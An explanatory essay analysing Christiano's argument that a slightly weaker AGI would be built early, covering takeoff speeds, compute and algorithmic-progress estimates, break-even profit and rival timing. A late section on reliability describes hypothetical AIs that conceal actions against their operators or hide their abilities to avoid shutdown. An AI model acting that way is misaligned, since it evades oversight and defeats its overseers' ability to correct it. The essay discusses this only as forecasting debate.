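# The incentive to build a slightly weaker AGI early, and what it means for profit and decisive strategic advantage

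## What is the argument for building a slightly weaker AGI early?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Researchers who expect AGI disagree about how it will arrive, and much of the disagreement is about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from modest effects on the world to overwhelming ones. In a slow takeoff, AI has large effects before the strongest systems arrive, while in a fast takeoff the strongest system appears while the world still looks fairly ordinary.

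This matters because the first developer might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for one actor to achieve complete world domination. A firm with most of a market doesn't meet that definition, and neither does the state with the best army. Whether an AI project could meet it depends a good deal on how far ahead of everyone else the project can get, which in turn depends on the shape of takeoff.

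Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the dispute to a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades and no single moment stands out. Yudkowsky expected AI to reach superhuman levels within a few hours to a few years, partly because AI systems would contribute to the next improvement. One project could hardly get far ahead of everyone else if Hanson was right, since it would be one contributor among thousands, but the first project to succeed could control the whole process if Yudkowsky was right.

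The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano later took the gradualist side in *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018). He defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows roughly 3% a year and doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be much faster than current growth. Christiano expected very powerful AI, enough for growth of perhaps 50% a year, to precede incredibly powerful AI by years rather than by months or decades.

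A slow takeoff in this sense brings AI's effects forward. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* points out that if the slow and fast curves reach the top on the same date, the slow one is higher until then. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky objected that this framing is misleading because the date is not fixed, and people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect the curve to reach the top later. Other writers don't use world output to measure takeoff. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measured it as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. The choice of measure affects how much a six-month head start is worth, since six months is an eighth of a four-year doubling but could be most of a very short takeoff.

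### Half the money, six months earlier

Christiano's essay makes the early-training argument in only a few sentences, under the heading "Train vs. test". It answers the objection that AGI might arrive in a sudden jump. A machine-learning system acquires its abilities during training, and can go from useless to impressive within one training run. Once the run is over, the developer can scale up its use as far as the available computers allow. There might therefore be no AGI in the spring and a great deal of it in the summer, all belonging to one developer.

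Christiano's reply was to change the comparison. What counts is the gap between the finished system and the best system that somebody could have finished a little earlier, and the speed of improvement inside a single run has little to do with that. Suppose a developer can raise some sum, $X, to train an AGI able to take over the world. Then, Christiano wrote in the passage that Yudkowsky and Christiano reproduce, it was "almost certainly worth it" for someone six months before to raise half as much and train an AGI that could "merely radically transform the world". That earlier developer would collect six months of "absurd profits". If $X is $10 billion, somebody could have had the transforming system for $5 billion half a year sooner. (The sum is made up, and Christiano's half and six months are best read as illustrations too.)

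The second half of Christiano's reply is about military force. If the later AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, someone could have spent less, earlier, to get a fairly large military advantage and used it to "take your stuff". He gave no figures for this half, but the lead would only have to be large enough to threaten a project that had not yet finished its own system.

The firm that later trains the stronger system may also earn the early profits, by selling the weaker one along the way. The military threat, however, requires a second party to build the weaker system. If one firm takes every step itself, the world still changes before the strongest system exists, but nobody has taken anything from that firm, and it may well be more likely to end up in control.

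The same reasoning applies to earlier systems. If it was worth spending half the money to build a weaker system six months early, a third developer might have spent a quarter of it a year early, and so on back until the system was too weak to repay its cost. Extended this way, the argument predicts a series of increasingly capable systems, each of which pays for itself, and that fits Christiano's expectation that the whole transition takes years. Predicting only one weaker system, six months before the strongest, would be a much smaller claim, and that system would not by itself produce a four-year doubling of world output.

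### The general case behind it

The reply about training follows a pattern found throughout the essay. In a short companion post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano reduced the case for slow takeoff to two claims: a cruder version of something is easier to build, and a cruder AGI would have almost as big an impact. He thought the history of technology supported this very well, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception. He answered most of the arguments for a sudden jump in the same way. He expected AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it, and AI that takes firms a moderate amount of time to put to use to come before AI they can use almost at once.

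The argument for building a slightly weaker AGI early assumes that it would be nearly as useful as the stronger version. The objection Christiano took most seriously was the step from chimpanzees to humans, where a modest biological change separates an animal with little effect on the planet from one that builds power stations. If the weaker AGI fell short in the way a chimpanzee does, nobody would pay for it. He answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so large improvements in those abilities were still easy to make. Developers, by contrast, will tune every system for usefulness, whatever their budget. If general reasoning turns out to be enormously helpful, they will accept slower or more expensive systems to get it early, and it will first appear in systems that are otherwise poor. This is a decent reason to expect that few large, easy gains will remain,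 but it concerns developers' incentives and can't rule out that some ability is unavailable below a certain level of technology.

Christiano was not certain of the conclusion. Astral Codex Ten reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. He could nonetheless write "almost certainly worth it" because the sentence about $X comes late in the essay and depends on the answers before it. Yudkowsky made this point in his exchange with Christiano. He wrote that if there are no sharp bends in the technology, in what minds can do with it, or in how the world responds, then it follows that one could make a lot of money from a more primitive version of anything able to take over the world. But he denied that the earlier sections had justified that assumption. The passage on training therefore adds little independent evidence for smooth progress, though it does explain why somebody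 would have a reason to build each intermediate system if progress is smooth.

### A forecast, and the advice one might draw from it

Christiano offered all this as evidence about how AI will arrive, not as advice to developers to hurry. The forecast and the advice are easy to confuse, but either can be right when the other is wrong.

The forecast only requires that some developer finds the early system worth building, wisely or not. Advice has to be good for the particular developer that follows it, and the forecast partly undercuts the advice. If every developer sees the same opportunity, several will build early systems at once, and the months of absurd profit will shrink as they compete. The opportunity is worth most to a developer whose rivals have missed it, which is also when the forecast is least likely to be right.

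Another version of the advice is addressed to everybody. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, by two writers outside OpenAI, reconstructs the argument they think Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is making, which is that reaching AGI soon and by gradual steps is safer than the alternatives. They present it as a charitable best guess at his reasoning. Whether or not they are right about him, the argument is about the world's safety, and private profit, however large, could not show that it is true.

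### The premises

Christiano never set the argument out in steps. Written as premises, it comes to this:

1. Someone could train the slightly weaker system months earlier and for much less money.
2. That system would be nearly as valuable as the stronger one, whether for output or for military purposes.
3. Its developer would keep enough of the value, after competition and imitation, to repay the cost.
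4. Whoever gained a military lead from it could use that lead before the stronger system was ready.
5. Some actor sees the opportunity in time and can raise the money.
6. That actor is willing to deploy the system.

The profit part of the argument depends on all of these assumptions except the fourth, and the military part on all except the third. If all six hold, no project can take control of everything in one surprising step while the world is still ordinary. By the time it finishes training, others will have grown rich from a similar system, and some of them may be able to stop it by force. A decisive strategic advantage may still be possible, because an early developer might turn one lead into a larger one. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has explored this possibility with a model of leads.

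Without the third premise, the profit half of the argument fails. Imitators catch up within weeks and prices fall, which benefits customers, and investors who foresee this don't invest. The half about decisive strategic advantage can still hold, because a government that wants a military lead has its own reason to fund the project. Without the fourth premise, the early developer still makes a fortune and the economy visibly changes, but a later project can still take control of everything. Yudkowsky described something close to this in the 2021 exchange, when he allowed that a firm might sell a superhuman translation system for six months and make a lot of money, then said that everyone still dies. Evidence of large early profits is therefore only weak evidence against a later seizure of power.

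Christiano and Yudkowsky partly agreed on the fifth premise. Christiano expected people to see AGI coming and invest heavily. In 2021 he put research and development spending at around $100 billion a year for computer hardware and $10 billion for AI. He expected investment to reach trillions before AGI arrived, with money so plentiful that the supply of skilled people would be the main limit. Anyone trying to leap ahead would then be competing with a whole industry. Yudkowsky also expected AGI to come from a deliberate project, but from a research prototype well ahead of anything on sale. He doubted that the slightly weaker system would be the one whose results persuade a board to spend $100 million on scaling up. Investors can miss an opportunity that is obvious in hindsight, and if they do, the forecast fails even though the calculations were correct.

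The sixth premise could fail through caution or through law. Yudkowsky thought that sensible developers would refrain from transforming the world until they could also prevent its destruction. He expected regulators to hold back much of the rest, since a country that forbids people to build houses will also forbid AI systems to build them. Delay alone weakens the premise, because the window is only six months. A system that takes five months to reach customers has one month left to earn money. If its developer keeps it inside the company, people outside will see little change and then a sudden one, even if the technology improved smoothly.

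Both halves of the argument fail if either of the first two premises is false. Yudkowsky objected mainly to the second, on the grounds that usefulness may have thresholds, so that a system just short of one is worth very little. The first premise could also be false if the obstacle is an idea that nobody has had yet. Half of $X would then not buy a working system, just as spending more on wings would not have let anyone beat the Wright brothers to powered flight. Christiano answered that such "secret sauce" has been uncommon in the history of technology, and that past applications of AI have depended relatively little on single key insights. If he is right, the first premise depends on how much capability a developer gives up by training six months sooner on half the budget.

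## How much weaker is a system trained earlier for less, and when does it pay?

A developer that trains six months sooner on half the budget gives up capability in two ways. It can afford only about half as much computation, and it has to use less efficient methods than those available six months later. Effective compute combines both losses in one number, the amount of computation in a training run multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data since some base date. If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the computation, each unit of computation counts for three times as much as before.

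Suppose training methods become 3 times as efficient each year. Over six months they become about 1.7 times as efficient (the square root of 3), so a developer that trains six months later with twice the money has about 3.5 times the effective compute of the earlier one. If efficiency grows 6x a year, the ratio is about 4.9. Both ratios are the same whatever the size of the earlier developer's budget. If cheaper chips also meant that a dollar bought 40% more computation each year (an assumed figure), the ratios would rise to about 4.1 and 5.8.

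### How fast do training methods improve?

The 3x figure goes back to *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study from Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI. It found that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) used a statistical model to place AI systems and tests on one scale, which allowed comparisons between systems that had never taken the same test. Its main estimate was 6x a year, with intervals from 2x to 50x across different families of models. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho's best guess was 10x a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x, though he warned that his guess might change from day to day.

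The ranges are wide because developers rarely publish how much computation they used, and most tests become too easy before anyone can follow a long trend on them. The estimates also mostly miss post-training, in which a developer refines a system after its main training run. One of Ho's models also assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. That is plainly false, and Ho reports a critic's argument that correcting it could lower the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

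Several estimates agree on 3x or 4x, but their agreement is weaker support than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, lists three of them: Epoch's halving time, a guess of about 4x by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 3x from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025). *The Price of Progress* measured the falling price of running AI systems, and a developer could make a system cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train.

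At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability halves every two months. That estimate is for catching up to a capability the field has already reached. A follower can train on the outputs of a larger existing system, but Ho points out that this doesn't let anyone reach a higher level than before with the same computation. The builder of the first AGI-like system would have no such system to learn from. The catch-up rate matters more for how quickly imitators would arrive. A range of 3x to 10x is more sensible for the gap between two systems that are each the best of their day.

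Even within that range, simple multiplication may understate the early developer's disadvantage. Ho describes experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10^15 arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If newer improvements also help large runs more than small ones, a half-size run gains less from them, and the difference is greater than 3.5. These runs were tiny, though, and the researchers had to extrapolate their results by a factor of 100,000 to reach the scale of recent large runs.

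### Six months on a capability scale

Leading developers already increase their spending at close to the rate implied by "half the money, six months earlier." According to Epoch AI's *Publications* page for November 2026, Anthropic's spending on compute grows 4x a year, or doubles every six months, and OpenAI's grows 3x a year. These figures cover all of each company's computing, not just one training run. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* also took 4x a year from Epoch as the growth rate of compute, and described better algorithms as comparably important. It is therefore reasonable to picture Christiano's slightly weaker system as the best model from six months earlier.

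The Epoch Capabilities Index gives an idea of how large that difference is. It combines many tests into a single score. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful. Since September 2024 the best score in Epoch AI's data has risen by 14 points a year, so six months corresponds to about seven points. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) scores 155.1 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) scores 162.5, a gap of 7.4 points. GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) score 150.0 and 156.2, a gap of 6.2 points.

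When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of tasks an AI system could complete half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes. If that still holds, a seven-point gain means tasks about 2.6 times as long. A customer whose tasks take people two hours might notice little difference between the two systems, but one whose tasks take a week might find that only the later system can do them.

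An index score doesn't measure how close either system is to AGI. Tom Davidson's framework offers one way to estimate this, by treating progress towards AGI as growth in effective compute. Open Philanthropy's report on the framework assumes that, with enough computation, developers could have trained AGI using the ideas and algorithms of 2020. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson's best guess is that AGI needs 10,000 times more effective compute than a system that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value. He interpolates for systems in between.

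On a logarithmic scale, a factor of 3.5 covers about 13% of the distance from 1 to 10,000. If the share of tasks a system can do rises evenly along that scale, then when the later system can do every task, the one from six months before could do about 89% of them. This assumption simplifies Davidson's model.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective compute of the later run relative to the earlier | Share of tasks the earlier system could do |
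|---|---|---|
| 2x | 2.8 | 91% |
| 3x | 3.5 | 89% |
| 6x | 4.9 | 86% |
| 10x | 6.3 | 84% |
| 50x | 14 | 77% |

The uncertainty about algorithms matters less than it seemed to above, since it moves the result by only 14 percentage points. The size of Davidson's gap matters more. If AGI needed only 100 times the effective compute of the 20% system, the earlier system would manage about 78% of tasks even with algorithms improving 3x a year. Someone who expects a fast takeoff will tend to believe in a small gap, and so should expect half the money to buy a system that is more than slightly weaker.

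Davidson's framework also includes a feedback loop that the table leaves out. Astral Codex Ten illustrates it with coding assistants. An AI that does 1% of the work of building its successor hardly changes the pace, but one that does half speeds it up a lot. If faster research tripled efficiency in six months instead of a year, the later run would have six times the effective compute of the earlier one. There is an early sign of such help in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, which reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year before. More code does not necessarily mean better training methods, but if the loop does get going, a six-month lead will contain more progress near AGI than it does now.

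### The break-even condition

Whether a system six months behind is a good purchase depends on what it earns before a stronger one replaces it. The early run pays for itself if

Training a weaker system early pays when (monthly sales − monthly cost of serving customers − monthly profit the firm would have made anyway) × months before someone overtakes the firm > cost of the run.

Some of the profit from a new model is profit the firm would have made anyway, which is easy to forget. If a developer already sells an older model, many of its customers will switch to the new one, but they would have kept paying for the older model without it.

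A hypothetical system that costs $10 billion to train and stays ahead for six months needs to bring in about $1.7 billion of additional profit each month to cover that cost. It could do that with monthly sales of $4 billion if serving customers costs $1.5 billion and the older models would have earned $0.8 billion. In this example, sales have to be more than twice the required additional profit. The table shows the additional monthly profit needed for other training costs and lengths of lead.

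| Cost of the run | 3 months ahead | 6 months ahead | 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $1.7 billion | $0.8 billion | $0.4 billion |
| $10 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.7 billion | $0.8 billion |
| $20 billion | $6.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.7 billion |

Halving the lead raises the monthly revenue needed to break even exactly as much as doubling the cost does. If the developer spends two of its six months on testing, the $10 billion system has to earn $2.5 billion a month in the remaining four. If the run has an even chance of failing, the developer should start it only if it expects a successful system to earn $3.3 billion a month over the full six months. Leads at the frontier can be short. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that the top position on one well-known index had "changed hands again" in November 2026.

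It isn't obvious which expenses to count in the cost of a training run. A developer that buys chips for the run still owns them afterwards, so the cost should include only the use of the chips for the months of the run, including whatever they could have earned by serving customers instead. Computation also isn't the only expense. Ho notes that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on data and on the simulated environments in which they train their systems. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, all of which the run in the example would have used up.

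The condition is also too strict because it ignores the value that remains after a system is overtaken. The system may go on selling for a year at a lower price, and its developer has learned something about how to train the next one. A firm could therefore sensibly accept a small loss over the months when its system leads, though these benefits would be hard to quantify in advance.

### Why a developer might wait

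A system that passes the break-even test may still be more profitable to train later. If methods improve 3x a year, the $10 billion system will cost about $5.8 billion in six months, and at 6x a year about $4.1 billion. A developer that will train this system eventually should compare the saving with what the system would earn in the meantime. Training now is better if the system would bring in more than about $0.7 billion a month at 3x, or $1 billion a month at 6x. These amounts are lower than $1.7 billion because they only have to cover the extra cost of training early. But if a stronger system will have taken the market in six months, there is no reason to train this one later, so it would have to earn the full $1.7 billion a month to justify training it now.

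When algorithms improve quickly, the early developer's system is therefore further behind the one that comes later, and the developer has paid more for something that will soon be cheap.

Sometimes the later, better system takes less compute to train. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 little more than five months later, in August. GPT-5 scores 150.0 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 137.6 for GPT-4.5, yet it used less training compute. Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training a smaller model. A rival that copied the GPT-4.5 approach in early 2025, hoping for a six-month lead, would have used more compute to get a weaker system. Epoch did not expect the pattern to last and predicted that training compute would rise again with GPT-6.

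A training run can even end with less effective compute than one that starts later. Suppose developers A and B have equally large computing clusters and finish on the same day, but A trains for twelve months and B for six, and neither can change its methods after starting. B uses half as much computation. If the efficiency of training methods grows 3x a year, B's methods are 1.7 times as efficient as A's, so B reaches 87% of A's effective compute at half the cost. If it grows 6x a year, B ends up 22% ahead.

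In *The longest training run* (2022), Epoch AI calculated that a developer trying to maximize effective compute by a fixed date should train for 1/g years, where g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. A longer run would lose more from outdated methods than it gained from additional time. Based on the hardware and software trends of 2022, Epoch concluded that runs longer than 14 or 15 months would make no sense. The same formula gives about 11 months if the growth factor is 3, 7 months if it is 6 and 5 months if it is 10. In practice, developers can adopt some improvements during a run, which loosens the limit. But the limit still rules out renting a small cluster and running it for a very long time as a cheap way to go early.

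### What rivals do to the timing

So far the developer has chosen its date as if nobody would react. The classic economic treatment of two firms that watch each other while deciding when to adopt a technology whose cost is falling is Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*. Preemption means acting earlier than would otherwise be best, so that a rival does not act first.

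Suppose, using the numbers above, that training costs fall 3x a year and the second developer waits until the system costs $10 billion to train. Until then, the leader has the market to itself and earns an additional $1.7 billion a month. If developer A trains the system seven months before developer B, it pays about $19 billion, which is $9 billion more than B will pay. It collects about $12 billion in the meantime, so it comes out almost $3 billion ahead of B, and no other date would be better for A.

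B can make the same calculation, and would rather have the $3 billion advantage itself. So it plans to go eight months ahead, A responds with nine, and each step costs more than the last. They stop at a little over twelve months, where the leader pays about $31 billion. The additional cost of $21 billion cancels out everything it earns from being alone, so leading is worth no more than following. The fear of being beaten has brought the system forward by more than five months, and the leader has spent its $3 billion advantage on expensive computation.

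Competition therefore supports Christiano's forecast, but only by using up the profit that made going early attractive.

Fudenberg and Tirole found limits to this result. If being first brings only a small advantage, both firms may choose to adopt late and at the same time. With more than two firms, the gains from leading and following need not be equal.

In *Better Late than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1995), the product gets better the longer a firm works on it, and each firm chooses one moment to enter the market. One firm may enter early with a modest product while the other keeps working and later sells a better one. The firms don't race, because each prefers its own position, and the late firm earns more. Hoppe and Lehmann-Grube (2001) also found an advantage for the later firm, in *Second-Mover Advantages in Dynamic Quality Competition*. If AI development were like this, somebody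 would still build the slightly weaker AGI and make money from it, but most of the money would go to whoever waited for the stronger one.

AI developers fit parts of both accounts, because costs fall and quality rises quickly. The assumption that a firm enters only once fits worst. OpenAI made ten of the 13 models that have set a record on Epoch AI's index since September 2024, including four between December 2025 and April 2026. A developer that releases a modest system in December can release a better one in February, so it needn't choose between being early and being good. It still faces that choice to some extent when computing power is scarce, because chips busy with a hasty training run can't be used for a better one.

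Fudenberg and Tirole also assumed that each firm sees what its rival does and can respond at once. AI developers keep their training runs secret and take months to respond, which changes the result. In an older model by Jennifer Reinganum, *On the Diffusion of New Technology* (1981), firms commit to their dates in advance, and the first to adopt does earn more. Developers make roughly this kind of commitment when they order chips and data centres far ahead. So a leader in AI can probably keep some of the gain from being first, but less than if its rivals were not trying to get there too.

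### Seeing it coming and raising the money

All of these calculations assume that a developer knows what it is buying, which is a fair assumption for capability. On 1 September 2026, Epoch fitted a straight line to the records on its index up to June. The line gave a score of about 165.8 for mid-September, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166.

That was closer than anyone should expect. For 10 December 2026 the same line gave 169.1, with a 90% interval from about 165.5 to 175.4. The interval covers about ten points, when six months of progress is worth seven, so the next record could be three months behind the trend or more than five months ahead of it. A single developer would know even less about its own next run, since the interval is for the best system that anyone produces. (Epoch changed its statistical method in November 2026, and the 173.4 that Zvi Mowshowitz reports for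 Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* can't be compared with this line.)

The payoff is much harder to predict. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard it expects of an employee. An investor who had predicted those scores perfectly would still not have known whether the systems could replace staff at a small research institute, which is the kind of fact the break-even condition depends on.

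Investors have funded scaling anyway. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year, roughly 90 times as much. Yudkowsky now looks wrong to have doubted that a slightly weaker system would persuade a board to spend $100 million on scaling up. His deeper worry, that the decisive improvement will come from a prototype nobody is selling, could still be right.

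Investors also don't have to foresee AGI. If each system is visibly better than the last, they only have to believe in the next one, and they can use the current one as evidence. This makes the fifth premise easier to satisfy as long as progress is smooth. If usefulness jumps at some point, the system just before the jump will look like a disappointing investment, and its developer may struggle to raise money for the system that would make the jump.

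Besides money, a developer needs chips, and Epoch AI describes demand for AI chips as continuing to outstrip supply. A newcomer that raised $5 billion tomorrow could not count on starting a $5 billion training run next month, because it would have needed to order the chips long before. The developers able to train a slightly weaker AGI six months early will therefore mostly be those that were already building large clusters for other reasons.

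## Would a slightly weaker system be worth nearly as much?

A system that can do 89% of the tasks a stronger one can isn't necessarily worth 89% as much. Christiano thought a slightly weaker AGI would have almost as big an impact as the stronger one, while Yudkowsky thought it might have hardly any.

The early-training argument works even if the weaker system's impact is much less than "almost as big". Suppose the stronger system would bring its owner $200 billion in six months (an invented figure). A weaker system with a tenth of the effect would bring in $20 billion, four times the cost of a $5 billion training run. It would cover that cost even if it were worth only 2.5% as much as the stronger system. But Yudkowsky's objection applies to these smaller fractions too. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he complained that the 2018 essay kept appealing to the intuition that a precursor with 95%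 of the technology should have at least 10% of the impact, an intuition he thought was wrong.

### Most of the technology, little of the effect

Yudkowsky argued that capability need not rise smoothly as AI methods improve, and that a system's effect on the world need not rise smoothly with its capability. He said AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, contained little that was new compared with earlier AI, yet broke the trend in how well computers played Go. As for effects on the world, he could think of no earlier company that shared nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas and became worth even a tenth as much as Amazon. He also knew of no cryptocurrency that preceded Bitcoin by a year, used most of the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

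Amazon is a weak example because a company with most of Bezos's ideas had to compete with Amazon itself, whereas the developer of a slightly weaker AGI would have six months without a stronger rival. Bitcoin is a better example because the earlier designs did not have to compete with a superior cryptocurrency.

Christiano responded to the example of AlphaGo by arguing that jumps happen where people have spent little. Individual programmers had written the best Go programs until a large laboratory took an interest, so big improvements were still cheap. He expected firms to invest trillions before AGI, which would leave few such gains. He added that he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending leapt from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year. AI is hardly neglected now, but most of the money is recent, as Anthropic's roughly 90-fold increase in compute spending since 2023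 illustrates. The field has therefore had less time to use up its easy gains than its size suggests.

How crowded a field looks also depends on how broadly it is defined. The Wright brothers had few rivals in powered flight, but many people were working on balloons and airships. If AGI comes from a method that only a handful of researchers are pursuing, it will seem in hindsight to have come from a neglected field. Christiano replies that a new method usually starts out worse than the one it replaces, and that in an important field investors notice it before it overtakes the old one. That seems right for solar panels and for deep learning, the training of large neural networks that underlies current AI. His argument is less reassuring if the new method improves quickly inside one secretive laboratory.

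Yudkowsky's other reason for expecting little impact was that institutions waste moderate amounts of cleverness. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if approval takes years. He thought an AI able to overcome such resistance, for example by manipulating officials, would already be dangerous. Christiano answered that better technology could still improve factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. He found it improbable that every country would refuse all of these improvements. Yudkowsky himself named AI coding tools as a lightly regulated product whose revenue might jump.

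### Self-improvement near the threshold

Christiano claimed that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI which is great at it. Yudkowsky answered with the example of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that can split others. The multiplication factor is the average number of further splits that each split causes. The reaction dies out if this factor is below 1, and grows until something stops it if the factor is above 1. Yudkowsky wrote that there is a "very huge gap in output behavior" between factors of 0.999 and 1.001.

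Suppose each improvement to an AI system leads, on average, to k further improvements. After n rounds, the total number of improvements is 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹, which equals (1 − kⁿ)/(1 − k).

| Rounds | Total at k = 0.9 | Total at k = 0.99 | Total at k = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 9.6 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 63 | 170 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 2.1 million |

Yudkowsky is right if the factors are 0.99 and 1.01 and there are 1,000 rounds. The factors differ by only about 2%, but the larger total is about 21,000 times the smaller. After ten rounds, the two totals are still almost the same. With his own figures of 0.999 and 1.001, the larger total is less than three times the smaller even after 1,000 rounds.

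The objection depends on how many rounds fit into the six months between the two systems. In a bomb, a round takes about ten billionths of a second. A round of AI improvement has so far involved experiments and often a new training run, which can take weeks or months. At one round a month, the six-month total is 5.9 below the threshold and 6.2 above it, too small a difference to notice. If a round takes four hours, six months contains about 1,100 rounds, and the system above the threshold ends up far ahead of the other. Yudkowsky expected AI to make the rounds much shorter. He thought mediocre self-improvement might precede great self-improvement by a month, or even an hour.

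The columns below 1 also support Christiano. One human idea leads to 10 improvements in total at a factor of 0.9 and to 100 at 0.99. A developer would pay a great deal for either system, and both come before the threshold. Christiano described an AI that makes the whole field of AI research twice as fast, which in this model is a factor of only 0.5. Research might then double in speed again after another six months, and again three months after that. He argued that if a system could improve itself explosively in a day, then years earlier there was one that could have done it in a month, and the earlier system would have been the one to do it.

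If Christiano's figures are taken literally, each doubling of research speed takes half as long as the one before, so all the remaining doublings fit into the 12 months after the first. Six months before the end of that process, the best system makes research four times as fast. That system would be well worth $5 billion, but it would be far less powerful than the best system six months later. So even if progress is gradual, the weaker system could easily repay its cost and still be worth only a small fraction of the stronger one. The figures were illustrative, though, and chip shortages or slow experiments would stretch the process out.

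Astral Codex Ten doubts that the nuclear comparison fits at all. Neutrons escape or get absorbed, but improvements to an AI don't disappear, so any system that can keep improving itself is above the threshold in some sense. The outcome depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier by more than the remaining problems get harder. There may also be no sharp line between AI that helps with research and AI that does it. In some laboratories, interns do most of the work but still need the professor for certain problems, and an AI could be in the same position. Predicting a sudden explosion means assuming that AI helps a little, then goes through a long stretch in which better technology adds nothing, then takes off. Astral Codex Ten sees no particular evidence for such a gap.

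### Acts that require complete reliability

Some acts are worthless unless they work every time. Yudkowsky's example was an AI that wants to act against its operators without their noticing. If it can hide only 95% of what its actions mean, it will do nothing, because it expects to get caught. A slightly more capable system that can hide everything will act against them, and it might arrive only hours later.

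Small differences in capability can matter a lot when a plan has many steps that must all go unnoticed. If a plan has 100 steps and each has an independent 95% chance of going unnoticed, the whole plan has a 0.6% chance of going unnoticed. If the chance for each step rises to 99.9%, the chance for the whole plan rises to 90%.

A system in this position might also hide its abilities from the people trying to sell them. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI that expects its developers to switch it off if they learn how close it is to building a superweapon. Its best strategy is to appear less capable for a year, during which the economy grows more slowly than the technology would allow. The developer would then have the slightly weaker system on schedule but would not get its full value.

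Christiano's general answer was that whatever the most dangerous system does, earlier systems could do practically the same thing. He also argued that by the time people leave a process entirely, they will be adding only a little to it, so removing them won't cause a sudden jump in output. Yudkowsky replied that this poorly described how cars replaced horses, or how humans stopped mattering in Go.

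Christiano is probably right about ordinary commercial work. A person can check the system's output, and a tool that is right 95% of the time can still save most of the labour. But nobody can check and correct a secret attack halfway through, so thresholds of this kind are a bigger problem for the military half of the early-training argument than for the profit half. Yudkowsky added that the military half assumes each owner can direct the strongest AI it can build. In his view, the decisive advantage comes from a system that has improved itself explosively, which he calls a "foom", and the system from six months before "did not do 95% of a foom".

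### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's main evidence that thresholds exist was human evolution. He said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of humans' brain technology but less than 10% of their effect on the environment. Astral Codex Ten notes that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but the first increase changed little while the second led to spaceships.

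Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technology. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this by comparing chimpanzees to a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Sales rise sharply once somebody notices, but a company that cared about profit would have noticed years earlier.

Yudkowsky did not think this settled the question. Evolution selected humans for chipping stone axes and outwitting each other, not for nuclear engineering, yet the resulting brain was general enough to build a reactor. Since natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, he inferred that some small change to an ape's brain must bring in a great many abilities at once, whatever evolution was selecting for. AI developers might come across something similar. He did accept that the path to generality should look somewhat different when people are deliberately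 looking for it.

As a commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* pointed out, simple changes that make an ape much better at accumulating culture existed, since humans evolved. The remaining disagreement is over whether AI developers would go a long time without finding the equivalent changes.

Recent experience suggests that they do overlook things, but not for very long. The post-training gain that put GPT-5 ahead of GPT-4.5 had been available to anyone who looked in the right place, and OpenAI exploited it within months. A few months is short compared with human evolution, but it is about as long as the lead that the early-training argument relies on.

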